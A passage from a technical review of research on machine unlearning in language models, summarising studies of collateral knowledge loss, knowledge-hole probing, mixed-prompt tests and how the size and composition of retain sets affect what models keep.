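Su and colleagues then tried to predict ρ for a new forget set before running any unlearning on it. They described each pair of texts, one to forget and one to test, with 80 features such as length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two texts' average embeddings. They fitted three standard statistical models to the outcomes of 90 earlier forget sets and tested them on subjects left out of the fitting. The best of the three models in each case explained between 53% and 87% of the variation in ρ, and between 58% and 89% on a tenth subject held back entirely. Choosing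 the best model after seeing the results inflates these numbers. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three models explained between 26% and 75% of the variation on the tenth subject.

The distance between the average embeddings was the strongest single feature, and the damage was smaller when the texts were further apart. For Llama, adding the other features to the distance features raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage from 0.43 to 0.54 for gradient ascent and from 0.35 to 0.56 for NPO. For UNDIAL, it stayed at about 0.6. Elsewhere, Su and colleagues report a rank correlation of at least 0.86 for UNDIAL on both models, apparently under the same procedure, so it is unclear how reliable the ranking is.

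A developer could use such predictions to decide where to add retain data. But the predictor has to be trained on completed unlearning runs, so it saves work only for a developer who expects many deletion requests on the same model.

### Questions of the same form

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, also looked for damage on questions that share only their sentence form with those in the forget set. For example, if the forget set contains "When was J. K. Rowling born?", this group includes "When was Nelson Mandela born?" Researchers had usually assumed that the knowledge most at risk concerned people connected with the forgotten person or people in the same profession.

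To compare the form of two questions, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the character edits needed to turn one question into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer question. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits and score nearly 0.9. Chang and Lee treated a score of at least 0.75 as the same form and a score of 0.4 or less as a different form. The score measures shared wording, which is a rough proxy for grammar.

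Chang and Lee trained Llama-3-8B to forget 150 questions about ten celebrities. They then tested it on 182 questions about associated people, 150 about others in the same profession and 212 about other subjects. Only the questions about other subjects had the same form as the forget set. Besides gradient ascent and NPO, they tested IDK, which trains the model to reply "I don't know", and DPO, which trains it to prefer such replies to the correct answers. They used no retain term in these runs and tuned them to forget by similar amounts. They scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines wording, meaning, factual agreement and the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the share of its original score that each group lost, calculated from their results.

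| Method | Associated people | Same profession | Same question form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| IDK | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

With every method, performance fell most on questions with the same form as the forget set, but it also fell heavily on the other groups. No group of questions differed from the forget set in both subject and form, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage was general.

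Chang and Lee also describe same-form questions as more vulnerable on TOFU, but the scores in their appendix suggest the opposite. Gradient ascent reduced scores by 35% on these questions and by 42% on differently worded questions about other invented authors. NPO harmed both groups equally, while IDK and DPO harmed the differently worded questions more. Each group had only 34 questions. All of them concern invented authors that the model learned about in the same fine-tuning, which may have made the groups too alike for form to matter.

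In the celebrity experiment, the difference persisted when the researchers reworded the test questions, so it was probably not just a reaction to familiar wording. After gradient ascent, scores fell by 56% on reworded same-form questions and by 49% on the others. One possible reason is that questions of the same form often ask for the same kind of fact. "When was X born?" and "What is X's date of birth?" both ask for a birth date, and unlearning many birth dates might weaken the model's ability to recall birth dates in general. Ji and colleagues' model lost Geoffrey Hinton's birth details after unlearning a document about Isaac Newton, which could be an example. Chang and Lee's data cannot separate the effect of a question's form from the effect of the kind of fact it asks for.

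Among the same-form questions, those about people lost 51% of their score after gradient ascent, while those about companies, creative works, fictional characters and products lost between 79% and 84%. If the damage depended on closeness to the forgotten subject, the questions about people should have lost the most. These numbers need some caution, because the paper lists identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

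Scores on same-form questions held up best when the retain set also consisted of same-form questions. With gradient ascent and a cross-entropy retain loss, the score on these questions was 0.54 with that retain set, 0.29 with one about associated people, and 0.24 with one about the same profession. The last two scores are lower than the 0.38 that gradient ascent reached without any retain set. Chang and Lee appear to have used the same groups for training and testing, so some of the advantage may come from training on the test questions.

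### What counts as close

Two texts can be close in topic, wording, sentence form or how a model represents them internally, and texts that are close in one of these ways are often far apart in another. In Rinberg and colleagues' search, the nearest neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange include an album called *Agent Orange*, the dye Citrus Red 2 and the colour orange. People can tell a near topic from a far one in that benchmark with 85% to 97% accuracy, but they do no better than chance when both topics are far away. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) therefore uses some test questions graded by distance in meaning and others that share only the form or the words of the forget set.

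Before unlearning, Xu and colleagues recorded the model's internal representation of each retain example. They calculated how far it lay from the average representation of the forget examples, relative to how much the forget examples varied in each direction. After unlearning, the model's answers had changed most on the retain examples closest to the forget set. The distances barely changed during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between steps, so a developer needs to calculate them only once.

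Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling uses these distances to draw nearby retain examples more often. They rank the retain examples from nearest to farthest and give each a weight

w = 1 + b · max(0, 1 − rank / (a·N))

where N is the size of the retain set, a is the fraction that counts as nearby and b sets the extra weight. The chance of drawing an example is proportional to its weight. Suppose the retain set has 1,000 examples, with a = 0.1 and b = 3, settings that Xu and colleagues used in one of their runs. The nearest example has a weight of almost 4, the 50th has 2.5, and every example from the 100th onward has 1. The nearest hundred then account for 22% of the draws instead of 10%, and each of the others comes up about 13% less often.

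Xu and colleagues tested the scheme as part of a method that uses reinforcement learning to make the model refuse questions about the forgotten person. Adding the scheme raised the neighbour score from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the forget score changed by half a point or less. The original model scored 87.6, so most of the loss remained. The neighbour score measures the same kind of knowledge that the scheme favours, and Xu and colleagues did not report MMLU results with and without the scheme, which might have shown a loss elsewhere. The scheme can only choose among examples already in the retain set, so it does not widen the set's coverage.

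### Near neighbours or distant knowledge

A developer with a fixed number of retain examples has good reason to use them near the forget set, where each item of knowledge is at greatest risk. But far more knowledge lies far from the forget set. If each of the ten Wikipedia domains held 1,000 facts and the model lost them at the rates in Su and colleagues' question check, it would lose 36 facts in the forgotten domain and 29 in each of the other nine, or 261 across those nine. That is about seven times as many facts lost from distant domains as from the forgotten one, and a real model contains knowledge from far more than ten domains.

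Including distant domains in a small retain set may still be a poor choice, because a few hundred examples can cover the knowledge around one subject much more thoroughly than everything else a model knows. The best split between nearby and distant examples depends on how much distant knowledge each additional example protects. Neither Chang and Lee nor Xu and colleagues measured this, because the retain sets they compared differed in which neighbours they favoured, and they tested the effects of those differences only on neighbours.

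## Why can a model pass standard tests and still have lost general knowledge?

Researchers usually report the side effects of unlearning as changes in a few benchmark scores, and these changes are often small. When Xu and colleagues used NPO, for example, MMLU accuracy hardly changed, although the model lost much of its knowledge of closely related subjects.

A benchmark score is an average over a limited number of questions, so a severe loss in a small area hardly changes it. Suppose a test has 1,000 random questions about everything a model knows, and unlearning destroys one fact in every 10,000. There is a 90% chance that the test includes none of the lost facts, and each one it does include lowers the score by only a tenth of a point. Yet those facts could include everything the model knew about a particular disease. Real benchmarks are also far from random samples. MMLU's four-choice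 exam questions cover few everyday subjects and never require the model to write an explanation. Su and colleagues also found that damage weakens with distance from the forget set, so a test on distant subjects measures only the mildest damage.

A test is even less informative if it overlaps the retain set, because training then protects the knowledge being tested. Scores on other material can move in the opposite direction from the test score. In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang made a model forget BBC News articles. When they used the raw text as the forget set, performance on knowledge the model should have kept fell by 25% to 46%, but in some of their runs scores on general world facts rose.

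### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, went looking for lost knowledge instead of relying on a fixed list of questions. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- The information in the forget set is not enough to answer it.

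The last condition excludes knowledge that the model was supposed to lose.

Ko and colleagues examined four unlearning methods. They used three of them to remove 50 harmful examples about drugs, weapons and banned substances from Mistral-7B, with TruthfulQA as the retain set. These were gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss, and LLMU, the method of Yao and colleagues, which also trains the model to give irrelevant answers to the harmful prompts. They ran each of these three until a classifier found no harmful answers. For the fourth, RMU, they used Li and colleagues' published model, a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned on biology papers.

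The first group of probes covers "adjacent" knowledge. A language model picked keywords from each forget example and wrote a harmless question about each keyword. For example, instructions for a pipe bomb might lead to questions about how plumbers use pipes or what potassium nitrate does in agriculture. A filter removed invalid questions and those answerable from the forget set, which left 161 prompts for the first three methods and 105 for RMU.

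For the second group, Ko and colleagues trained another model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. GPT-4o mini graded each question together with the unlearned model's answer. An invalid question scored 0, and a valid question with a gibberish answer scored 10. Other valid questions scored between 0 and 9, with higher scores for worse answers. A bonus for variety discouraged repeats of successful prompts. The search started from the adjacent questions and from questions based on the retain set. Ko and colleagues kept only the prompts that scored 10, then filtered them and removed near-duplicates, which left 75 prompts for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other methods.

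GPT-4o mini then graded the answers of the original and unlearned models from 1 to 10. The table gives average grades and benchmark scores before and after unlearning, along with the share of prompts whose answers received the lowest grade afterwards.

| Measure | LLMU | Gradient ascent with KL | NPO with cross-entropy | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent prompts, average grade | 7.3 → 3.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 7.8 → 4.5 |
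| Adjacent prompts, lowest grade | 38.5% | 75.2% | 31.7% | 45.7% |
| Searched prompts, average grade | 5.9 → 1.1 | 6.1 → 1.1 | 6.2 → 1.2 | 7.7 → 1.0 |
| Searched prompts, lowest grade | 89.4% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 98.7% |
| MMLU | 0.535 → 0.512 | 0.535 → 0.516 | 0.535 → 0.536 | 0.585 → 0.574 |
| MT-Bench | 6.70 → 5.08 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 7.26 → 6.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.560 → 0.607 | 0.560 → 0.581 | 0.560 → 0.575 | 0.553 → 0.553 |

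RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by only 1.1 points, yet nearly half of the adjacent prompts received the lowest grade. These results are compatible because MMLU accuracy would have fallen by about one point if RMU had made the model guess on 3% of the questions and had not affected the rest.

TruthfulQA scores rose with all three methods that used it as the retain set, and stayed the same with RMU, which did not use it. A developer who checked LLMU on TruthfulQA alone would have concluded that the model had improved. But the same model's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades, fell from 6.70 to 5.08. A standard test could therefore detect the damage from LLMU if it was unlike the retain set.

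### How much knowledge was lost?

For RMU, 74 of 75 prompts (98.7%) received the lowest grade. The search kept only prompts that had already drawn the worst possible answers, so this rate does not show how much the model had lost. A search of this kind gives a failure rate near 100% whether a model has a hundred gaps in its knowledge or a million. The comparison with the original model is also biased, because almost any other model will do better on prompts chosen for the unlearned model's failures. Ko and colleagues wrote the adjacent prompts without looking at the unlearned model's answers, so those prompts give a fairer rate, but only for questions about keywords from the forget set.

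RMU's failures were also mostly close to the forgotten subject. The search started partly from questions about unrelated Wikipedia articles, but the prompts it found were about viral genetics, vaccines, diagnostics and similar topics. One was about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. With the other three methods, the model also failed on questions about cooking, folklore, history and entertainment. After gradient ascent it could not explain how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, and after NPO it could not say how to catch a butterfly.

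In many of these answers, the models fail to write coherently, which doesn't necessarily mean they have lost the facts. When asked how to wash hands, the model unlearned with gradient ascent began with sensible advice about soap and then repeated the word "here". The NPO model correctly began to define a lethal dose as an amount of a substance, then repeated "1. a". Such a model might still pick the right letter on a multiple-choice exam, so part of the gap between MMLU and the probes may come from the form of the answers. The LLMU model instead wrote readable text on the wrong subject. It answered a question about healthy teeth with a sentence about eating raw fish, which is unsurprising because LLMU trains on irrelevant answers.

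The damage also depended on when training stopped. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model still gave harmful answers to 4% of the forget prompts, and its average grade on the adjacent prompts was 7.0, close to the original 7.3. By step 740, the harmful answers had disappeared and the grade had dropped to 3.4. Nearly all the damage to adjacent knowledge occurred as training removed the last few harmful answers. But stopping at step 600 would still have left holes, because the search found prompts with an average grade of 1.3 at that step.

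These three methods trained only LoRA adapters. When Ko and colleagues used LLMU to update all of the model's weights at a lower learning rate, the average grade fell to 5.2 on adjacent prompts and 2.4 on searched prompts. The MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.62. The adjacent grade had a standard deviation of about two points, so the damage can vary widely between runs with the same training setup.

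### Attempts to repair the holes

A developer who finds holes can try to teach the model the missing answers. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the adjacent and searched prompts, using either a KL or a cross-entropy loss. With KL, none of these prompts still received the lowest grade, but the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the forget prompts. With cross-entropy, it gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget prompts, and 65.5% of the prompts found by a new search received the lowest grade. The fine-tuning prompts had passed a filter against overlap with the forget set, so harmless text was enough to bring back the unwanted behaviour. The KL loss probably brought back more of it because it trains the model to match all of the original model's predicted probabilities.

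As another remedy, they added the holes to the retain set and unlearned again. They replaced 700 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions with 600 searched prompts and 100 adjacent ones, ran LLMU until the harmful answers were gone, and searched the new model for holes. They did this for three rounds.

| Round | Adjacent prompts with lowest grade | Newly searched prompts with lowest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLMU run | 38.5% | 89.4% |
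| 1 | 8.1% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 27.6% | 91.7% |

The last column is weak evidence about whether the holes became rarer, because each search again kept only failures. It does show that searches still found many holes after every round. The adjacent results for the first three rounds vary widely from round to round, even though they include prompts that were in the retain set.

Ko and colleagues added 600 searched prompts and 100 adjacent prompts to the retain set. After the first round, 62% of the searched prompts still received a grade below 2, down from 90%, as did 12 of the adjacent prompts, down from 39. Including a question in the retain set helped, but often not enough to preserve the answer. The first round also replaced old retain data with new data without enlarging the set, so the experiment doesn't show how a steadily growing retain set would perform.

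### Holes in models that read images

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar damage in models that take both images and text. Its probes reuse the form of the forgotten answers instead of the keywords. The researchers took a harmful answer, extracted a general pattern such as a list of steps or a phrase like "fill A with B", and wrote a new task with the same pattern about a harmless topic such as cooking or gardening.

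They used RMU to make LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearn harmful image questions, with science questions as the retain set. GPT-4o's average grade for the model's answers to the probes fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10, but the score on MMVet, a general test of image understanding, rose from 23.8 to 25.3. The score on VizWiz, another standard test, which uses blind people's questions about photographs, fell from 39.6 to 31.7, so at least one standard test showed the loss. A method that trains the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the probe grade to 3.96, partly because the model refused 32.5% of the harmless tasks.

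You and colleagues attribute the holes to a forget loss that penalises everything in a harmful answer, including ordinary sentence patterns. Their remedy, SPAR, uses a frozen copy of the model, fine-tuned on the retain set, to find the main directions in which its activations vary on the forget examples. They assume these directions carry general patterns and remove them from the activations before computing the forget loss. They also train the model on the forget text with the content words masked and the image blanked out. On LLaVA, this restored the grade to 7.07 while unsafe answers fell from 65% to zero. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the grade stayed at 7.16, but unsafe answers rose from 17% to 80%. You and colleagues suspect that the method treated that model's tendency to refuse as a general pattern, and that its smaller internal representations made patterns and content harder to separate.

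The choice of test subject matters with images too. In *AUVIC* (2025), removing Donald Trump from a model also damaged its recognition of Joe Biden and Boris Johnson, while its recognition of Hello Kitty was largely unaffected. A benchmark made up of cartoon characters would not have revealed this damage.

### Questions that mix forgotten and retained subjects

Most evaluations test forgotten and retained subjects in separate prompts. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, argues that this lets a method succeed just by sorting each prompt into one group or the other. Real questions can be harder to sort. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines, which is a medical question about a toxin that could also be used as a weapon.

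Hu and colleagues built a benchmark, BLUR, that combines a question from the forget set with an unrelated one that the model should still answer. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror, then asks for the name of a kingdom in a different series of novels. They scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the original model's answer to the second question reappeared in the unlearned model's output. The table shows the results for gradient ascent with a KL retain loss.

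| Forgotten subject | Retain question alone | Retain question joined to a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Famous people (RWKU) | 0.26 | 0.09 |

Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's score on the joined questions, so some of the drop may not be due to unlearning. In one of their examples, the original model worded Euler's theorem differently when the question about it came second, which would have lowered its score too.

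In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test that included the missing comparison. They put a WMDP example in front of each MMLU question and graded only the answer to the MMLU question. The original Zephyr-7B scored 58.1% on MMLU alone and 55.9% with the WMDP example in front. After RMU, the scores were 56.5% and 29.5%, and guessing would give 25%. The RMU model correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it produced nonsense when the same question followed a preface mentioning biosecurity.

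This failure differs from losing a fact, since the model still answers the question when it is asked alone. The activations that RMU scrambles on a hazardous passage can apparently disrupt whatever follows it in the prompt. Ling and colleagues instead pull those activations towards the activations of similar retain text. With the example placed before the question, their model scored 43.0% in one run. When they reversed the direction of the pull, the score fell to 24.0%. Ordinary MMLU accuracy was almost the same, at 56.6% and 57.1%, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

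A single word can trigger the problem. Hu and colleagues replaced one wrong answer choice in each MMLU question with a term common in the forget set, such as the name of a viral protein in an algebra question. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the methods based on gradient ascent and NPO were hardly affected. The researchers suggest that those methods made the forgotten terms so improbable that the model ruled them out as answers.

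Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, give models prompts that mix retain and forget questions, then subtract the score on the forget questions from the score on the retain questions, so a perfect result is 1. One method that trains the model towards uniform guesses on forgotten authors did well on separate TOFU questions, scoring 0.72 for utility and 0.97 for forgetting, but scored only 0.04 on this measure. Models trained to reply "I don't know" also often failed the second of two retain questions, even when the prompt mentioned no forgotten subject. Some failures on joined questions may therefore come from training on one question at a time. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) uses a single natural question about one forgotten author and one retained author, which is closer to ordinary use.

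### Audits built from knowledge graphs

All these tests depend on which questions their designers write. Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, start from a list of facts instead. Their program, LUCID, turns a collection of text into a knowledge graph, in which each fact links two things by a relation, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School". A language model then writes roughly four questions for each fact.

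Jiang and colleagues applied LUCID to the news and book collections in MUSE and extracted 24,763 facts from the news to be forgotten and 41,123 from the books. MUSE's questions covered 0.78% of the news facts and 7.11% of the book facts. These figures overstate the coverage, because the researchers counted a fact as covered if the two things it links appeared in the questions, even if no question tested the relation between them.

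About a third of the facts to be forgotten also appeared in the retain data, so a correctly unlearned model should still know them. The overlap was especially high in MUSE, where 2,449 of the 2,922 book facts covered by the questions were also in the retain data. A model that kept such a fact would appear to have failed at forgetting, and a developer who trained until it was gone would destroy knowledge worth keeping. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* likewise argues that a benchmark cannot detect collateral damage unless it distinguishes precisely between what should be forgotten and what should be kept. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues) tests the overlap directly, using documents that contain both shared facts and facts found only in the forget set.

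LUCID removes the shared facts before it writes its questions, which leaves 69,609 for the news and 111,855 for the books. In a manual check, only 76% of the extracted news facts and 61% of the book facts were accurate. The program also misses shared facts unless both collections yield exactly the same wording.

So far, LUCID tests only whether a model has forgotten, and Jiang and colleagues leave testing retained knowledge to future work. Such a test would need to compare the unlearned model's answers with the original model's, because the original model answered only 34% of the news questions correctly. A graph of the retain set would also contain only the knowledge that set covers, so finding other losses would require facts from text outside the forget and retain sets, such as the Wikipedia articles that Rinberg and colleagues used.

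## Does a larger or better chosen retain set solve the problem?

A retain set that covers more kinds of knowledge can prevent much of the collateral forgetting, but more text of the same kind may add little protection, so size and composition need separate tests. Ko and colleagues repeatedly added the holes they discovered to the retain set while keeping its size the same, and Xu and colleagues sampled near neighbours only from examples already in the set.

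Developers mostly choose retain data by rule of thumb. To make a model forget a person, *Opt-Out* (2024) retains facts about ten other people whose popular Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page, on the grounds that general text may not separate the person from related knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines such neighbouring data with general text. Bae and colleagues object that collecting enough good retain data delays the response to a deletion request. The retain sets they list for four benchmarks range from 150 to 3,800 examples.

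### Questions graded by distance

The most detailed test of retain set composition so far is SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events), which *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduced in July 2026. It covers four topics that models learn about in pretraining and lists 25 facts to remove for each. One topic is the 1986 Challenger disaster, and its facts include that the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

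Direct questions name the disaster and ask for the fact, and reverse questions give the fact and ask which shuttle it concerns. Indirect questions, which appear only in the test, refer to "the disaster of January 1986" instead of naming it. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it in response to any version of any question.

The retain questions fall into four groups:

- **Distance in meaning.** Sixteen tiers run from tier 0, on the shuttle Challenger itself (such as the year of its first flight), through the loss of the shuttle Columbia to other accidents and space missions.
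- **Same form.** One question asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres.
- **Shared words.** One asks for the depth of Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean floor.
- **General knowledge.** One asks when Julius Caesar died.

The training data contains half of the questions from tiers 0 to 10, half of the same-form and shared-word questions, and a third of the general ones. The test uses the rest, plus tiers 11 to 15, which never appear in training. A full retain set has 425 to 450 different questions, or 17 to 18 for each fact the model should forget.

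### A model can memorise its retain set

For comparison, the researchers built a narrower training set, LKF*, modelled on an earlier benchmark of lesser-known facts. Its forget set has only direct questions, and its 125 retain questions all come from tiers 1 to 5. The researchers used LKF* to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster. The table shows accuracy in percent for four methods, including their own, JensUn++, which is explained later in this section.

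| Questions | Before unlearning | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | JensUn++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain questions from training, reworded | 27.7 | 44.9 | 76.5 | 26.1 | 24.1 |
| New questions from the same tiers | 36.0 | 13.6 | 20.8 | 37.6 | 32.0 |
| The shuttle itself (tier 0) | 44.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Same form | 36.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| Shared words | 70.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
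| General knowledge | 86.0 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 84.0 | 87.0 |

The GradDiff model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 44.9% on the questions in its retain set, but fell from 36.0% to 13.6% on new questions from the same five tiers and from 86% to 64% on general knowledge. A developer who tested only the retain questions would have missed these losses. The retain set included the right subjects, but 25 questions per tier did not protect the other facts in that tier.

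The model originally knew the answers to only about a quarter of the training questions, so GradDiff and NPO must have taught it new answers to produce the rise on those questions. Both methods train on the correct answer to each retain question, whether or not the original model knew it. RMU and JensUn++ instead train the model to behave as it did before, mistakes included, and they lost little or nothing on new questions from these tiers. Part of the damage under GradDiff and NPO may therefore come from their type of retain loss, not only from the narrow coverage.

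Coverage better explains the losses on tier 0, where all four methods did badly. LKF* has no retain questions about the shuttle itself, so nothing in the training separates the shuttle from the disaster. The JensUn++ model refused to say when Challenger first flew. The name alone was enough to disrupt the RMU model, which produced gibberish on all ten harmless test questions that contained the word "Challenger", including one about the letters in the word. It gave readable answers when the researchers wrote the name in lower case.

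### What wider coverage changed

The researchers then trained the same methods on SUITE's own data. The next table compares the two training sets on the full SUITE test. JensUn is the earlier version of JensUn++. Before unlearning, the model could recall all 25 facts and answered 51.1% of the retain questions correctly.

| Method | Facts still recoverable, LKF* → SUITE | Retain accuracy, LKF* → SUITE |
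|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16% → 4% | 23.8% → 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% → 12% | 40.8% → 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% → 100% | 46.9% → 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% → 0% | 45.7% → 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% → 0% | 47.1% → 50.5% |

GradDiff recovered more than three quarters of the accuracy it had lost with the narrower data. NPO forgot far better but retained slightly less, so its better forgetting may have offset any benefit from the wider retain set. RMU still failed to remove the facts. Raising its learning rate tenfold left 76% of them recoverable and cut MMLU accuracy to 23.5%, no better than guessing.

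These gains do not all come from wider coverage. SUITE has more than three times as many different retain questions as LKF*, so size and composition changed together. It also adds reverse questions to the forget set, which probably explains much of the improvement in forgetting. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset, and the GradDiff run on SUITE used a tenth of the learning rate used on LKF*. The lower rate alone could have reduced the damage.

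The comparison is fairer for JensUn, which used the same retain weight with both datasets, although its learning rate was higher with the broader one. It scored 48.8% on SUITE's retain questions with the broader data and 45.7% with the narrower LKF*. That is a gain of about three points, compared with 21 for GradDiff.

Another experiment left out one group of SUITE's retain questions at a time and kept the amount of training the same. JensUn++ scored 50.5% with the full set, 48.5% without the same-form questions, 49.5% without the shared-word questions and 50.0% without the general knowledge questions. Accuracy on shared-word questions rose from 62% to 68% when the training contained none of them. Differences this small could be chance, and some groups may substitute for others, since tier 0 also contains the word "Challenger".

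Tier 0 was not the only omission, although coverage seems to matter most there. After unlearning with JensUn++, the model answered none of the tier 0 questions when trained on LKF* and 36% when trained on SUITE, compared with 44% before unlearning. Across the whole test, the method mattered at least as much as the data, since JensUn++ with the narrow LKF* set retained more knowledge than GradDiff with the wider SUITE set.

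### How JensUn++ works

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten topic and to answer all others as before. Both losses use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½·KL(p ‖ m) + ½·KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2

This quantity never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, so the forget loss cannot grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. On retain questions, p is the current model's distribution and q is the original model's. On forget questions, q puts all its probability on the next token of a fixed refusal such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." The first token gets half the weight in each loss because a wrong first word can make the rest of the answer wrong.

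A model that learns to refuse only at the start of an answer may still finish one that has already begun. The researchers therefore insert the first few tokens of the original answer into half of the forget examples and train the model to switch to the refusal after them. Without this step, 48% of the facts remained recoverable.

The method also adjusts the balance between the two losses as training proceeds. It multiplies the forget loss by

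α = ‖g_r‖ / (‖g_f‖ + ε)

where g_f and g_r here are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the logits, and ε is a tiny constant. The scaled forget gradient is then about as large as the retain gradient, and a further weight of 0.33 reduces it to a third. The scaling applies only once both losses have passed a small threshold. Otherwise training could never start, because the retain gradient is zero at first.

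Finally, each training step pairs a forget question with a retain question in the same format. For example, the question about Usain Bolt is paired with the one about the seconds after liftoff, so the model cannot use the form of a question to decide whether to refuse. Without pairing, JensUn++ retained 48.0% instead of 50.5%. The other methods forgot less without pairing. With GradDiff, for example, the share of recoverable facts rose from 4% to 40%.

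In a harder test, the researchers removed all four topics one after another from Llama and from another small model, Ministral-3-3B. The results are averages over the topics:

| Model and method | Facts still recoverable | All retain questions | Tiers 11–15 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 95% | 53.2% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama, GradDiff | 38% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama, JensUn++ | 3% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
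| Ministral, before unlearning | 88% | 53.1% | 58.8% | 65.3% |
| Ministral, GradDiff | 6% | 39.9% | 38.6% | 65.6% |
| Ministral, JensUn++ | 3% | 50.1% | 53.0% | 64.5% |

Every method in this table trained on SUITE's wide retain set, but not on questions from tiers 11 to 15. On those tiers in Ministral, GradDiff lost 20 points and JensUn++ lost about six, so even a carefully built retain set gave little protection outside its coverage when the method was poor. The largest remaining loss for JensUn++ was in tier 0, closest to the forgotten facts, where it scored 2.7 to 9.4 points below the original across three models.

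### Twenty-five examples instead of 500

Ling and colleagues tested size separately from composition in October 2026. Their method, RA², pulls the activations for forget text towards those for similar retain text. It stores reference activations, called anchors, taken from the retain text at one layer of the model. It chooses 5,000 anchors by repeatedly adding the activation farthest from those it already has, so that they spread over the whole range of ordinary text. As training continues, it updates their positions using further retain text.

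For each token of forget text, RA² finds the three anchors nearest to its activation v. Nearer anchors receive more weight:

w_j = exp(−d_j/τ) / sum of exp(−d_i/τ) over the three anchors

Here d_j is the distance from v to anchor j, defined as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to the nearest anchor. If the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and τ is 0.1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Training then minimises the weighted average distance. A separate retain loss, like RMU's, penalises changes to a later layer's activations on retain text.

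Ling and colleagues ran RA² on the hazardous subjects in WMDP, first with 500 WikiText examples as the retain set, then with nested subsets of them. They showed the model the same total number of examples each time, so they repeated the 25 examples in the smallest subset many times. They tested the model on ordinary MMLU and on three variants that bring a harmless question closer to the forgotten subject.

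| Different retain examples | MMLU | MMLU with forget-related content inserted | MMLU after a WMDP example | MMLU after a harmful-sounding cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56% | 56.67% | 41.77% | 56.25% |
| 250 | 52.85% | 53.21% | 44.19% | 48.44% |
| 100 | 55.90% | 58.28% | 52.04% | 53.12% |
| 50 | 54.90% | 57.41% | 50.11% | 50.00% |
| 25 | 56.03% | 58.11% | 51.82% | 48.44% |

Cutting the retain set by 95% lowered MMLU accuracy by only half a point, and the second-largest set gave the worst result. Scores near the forgotten subject also followed no clear pattern. From the largest set to the smallest, accuracy after a WMDP example rose by ten points, while accuracy after a harmful-sounding cue fell by almost eight. The scores after the harmful-sounding cue are all multiples of 1/64, so that fall may be only five questions.

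The ten-point rise may only mean that the model forgot less. Ling and colleagues do not report WMDP accuracy for the smaller sets, so their results don't rule this out. In another of their experiments, a weaker pull towards the anchors raised accuracy after a WMDP example from 44.6% to 53.9%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy from 30.6% to 49.7%.

The 25 examples may have been enough for MMLU because RA² protects activations rather than particular answers. Each token of retain text supplies its own activation, and even a few encyclopedia passages exercise much of the grammar and general processing that the model needs for any question. RA² also does not reward memorising correct answers, whereas GradDiff and NPO did with LKF*, so a small retain set repeated many times might do much more harm with those methods.

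### Could MMLU have detected the loss?

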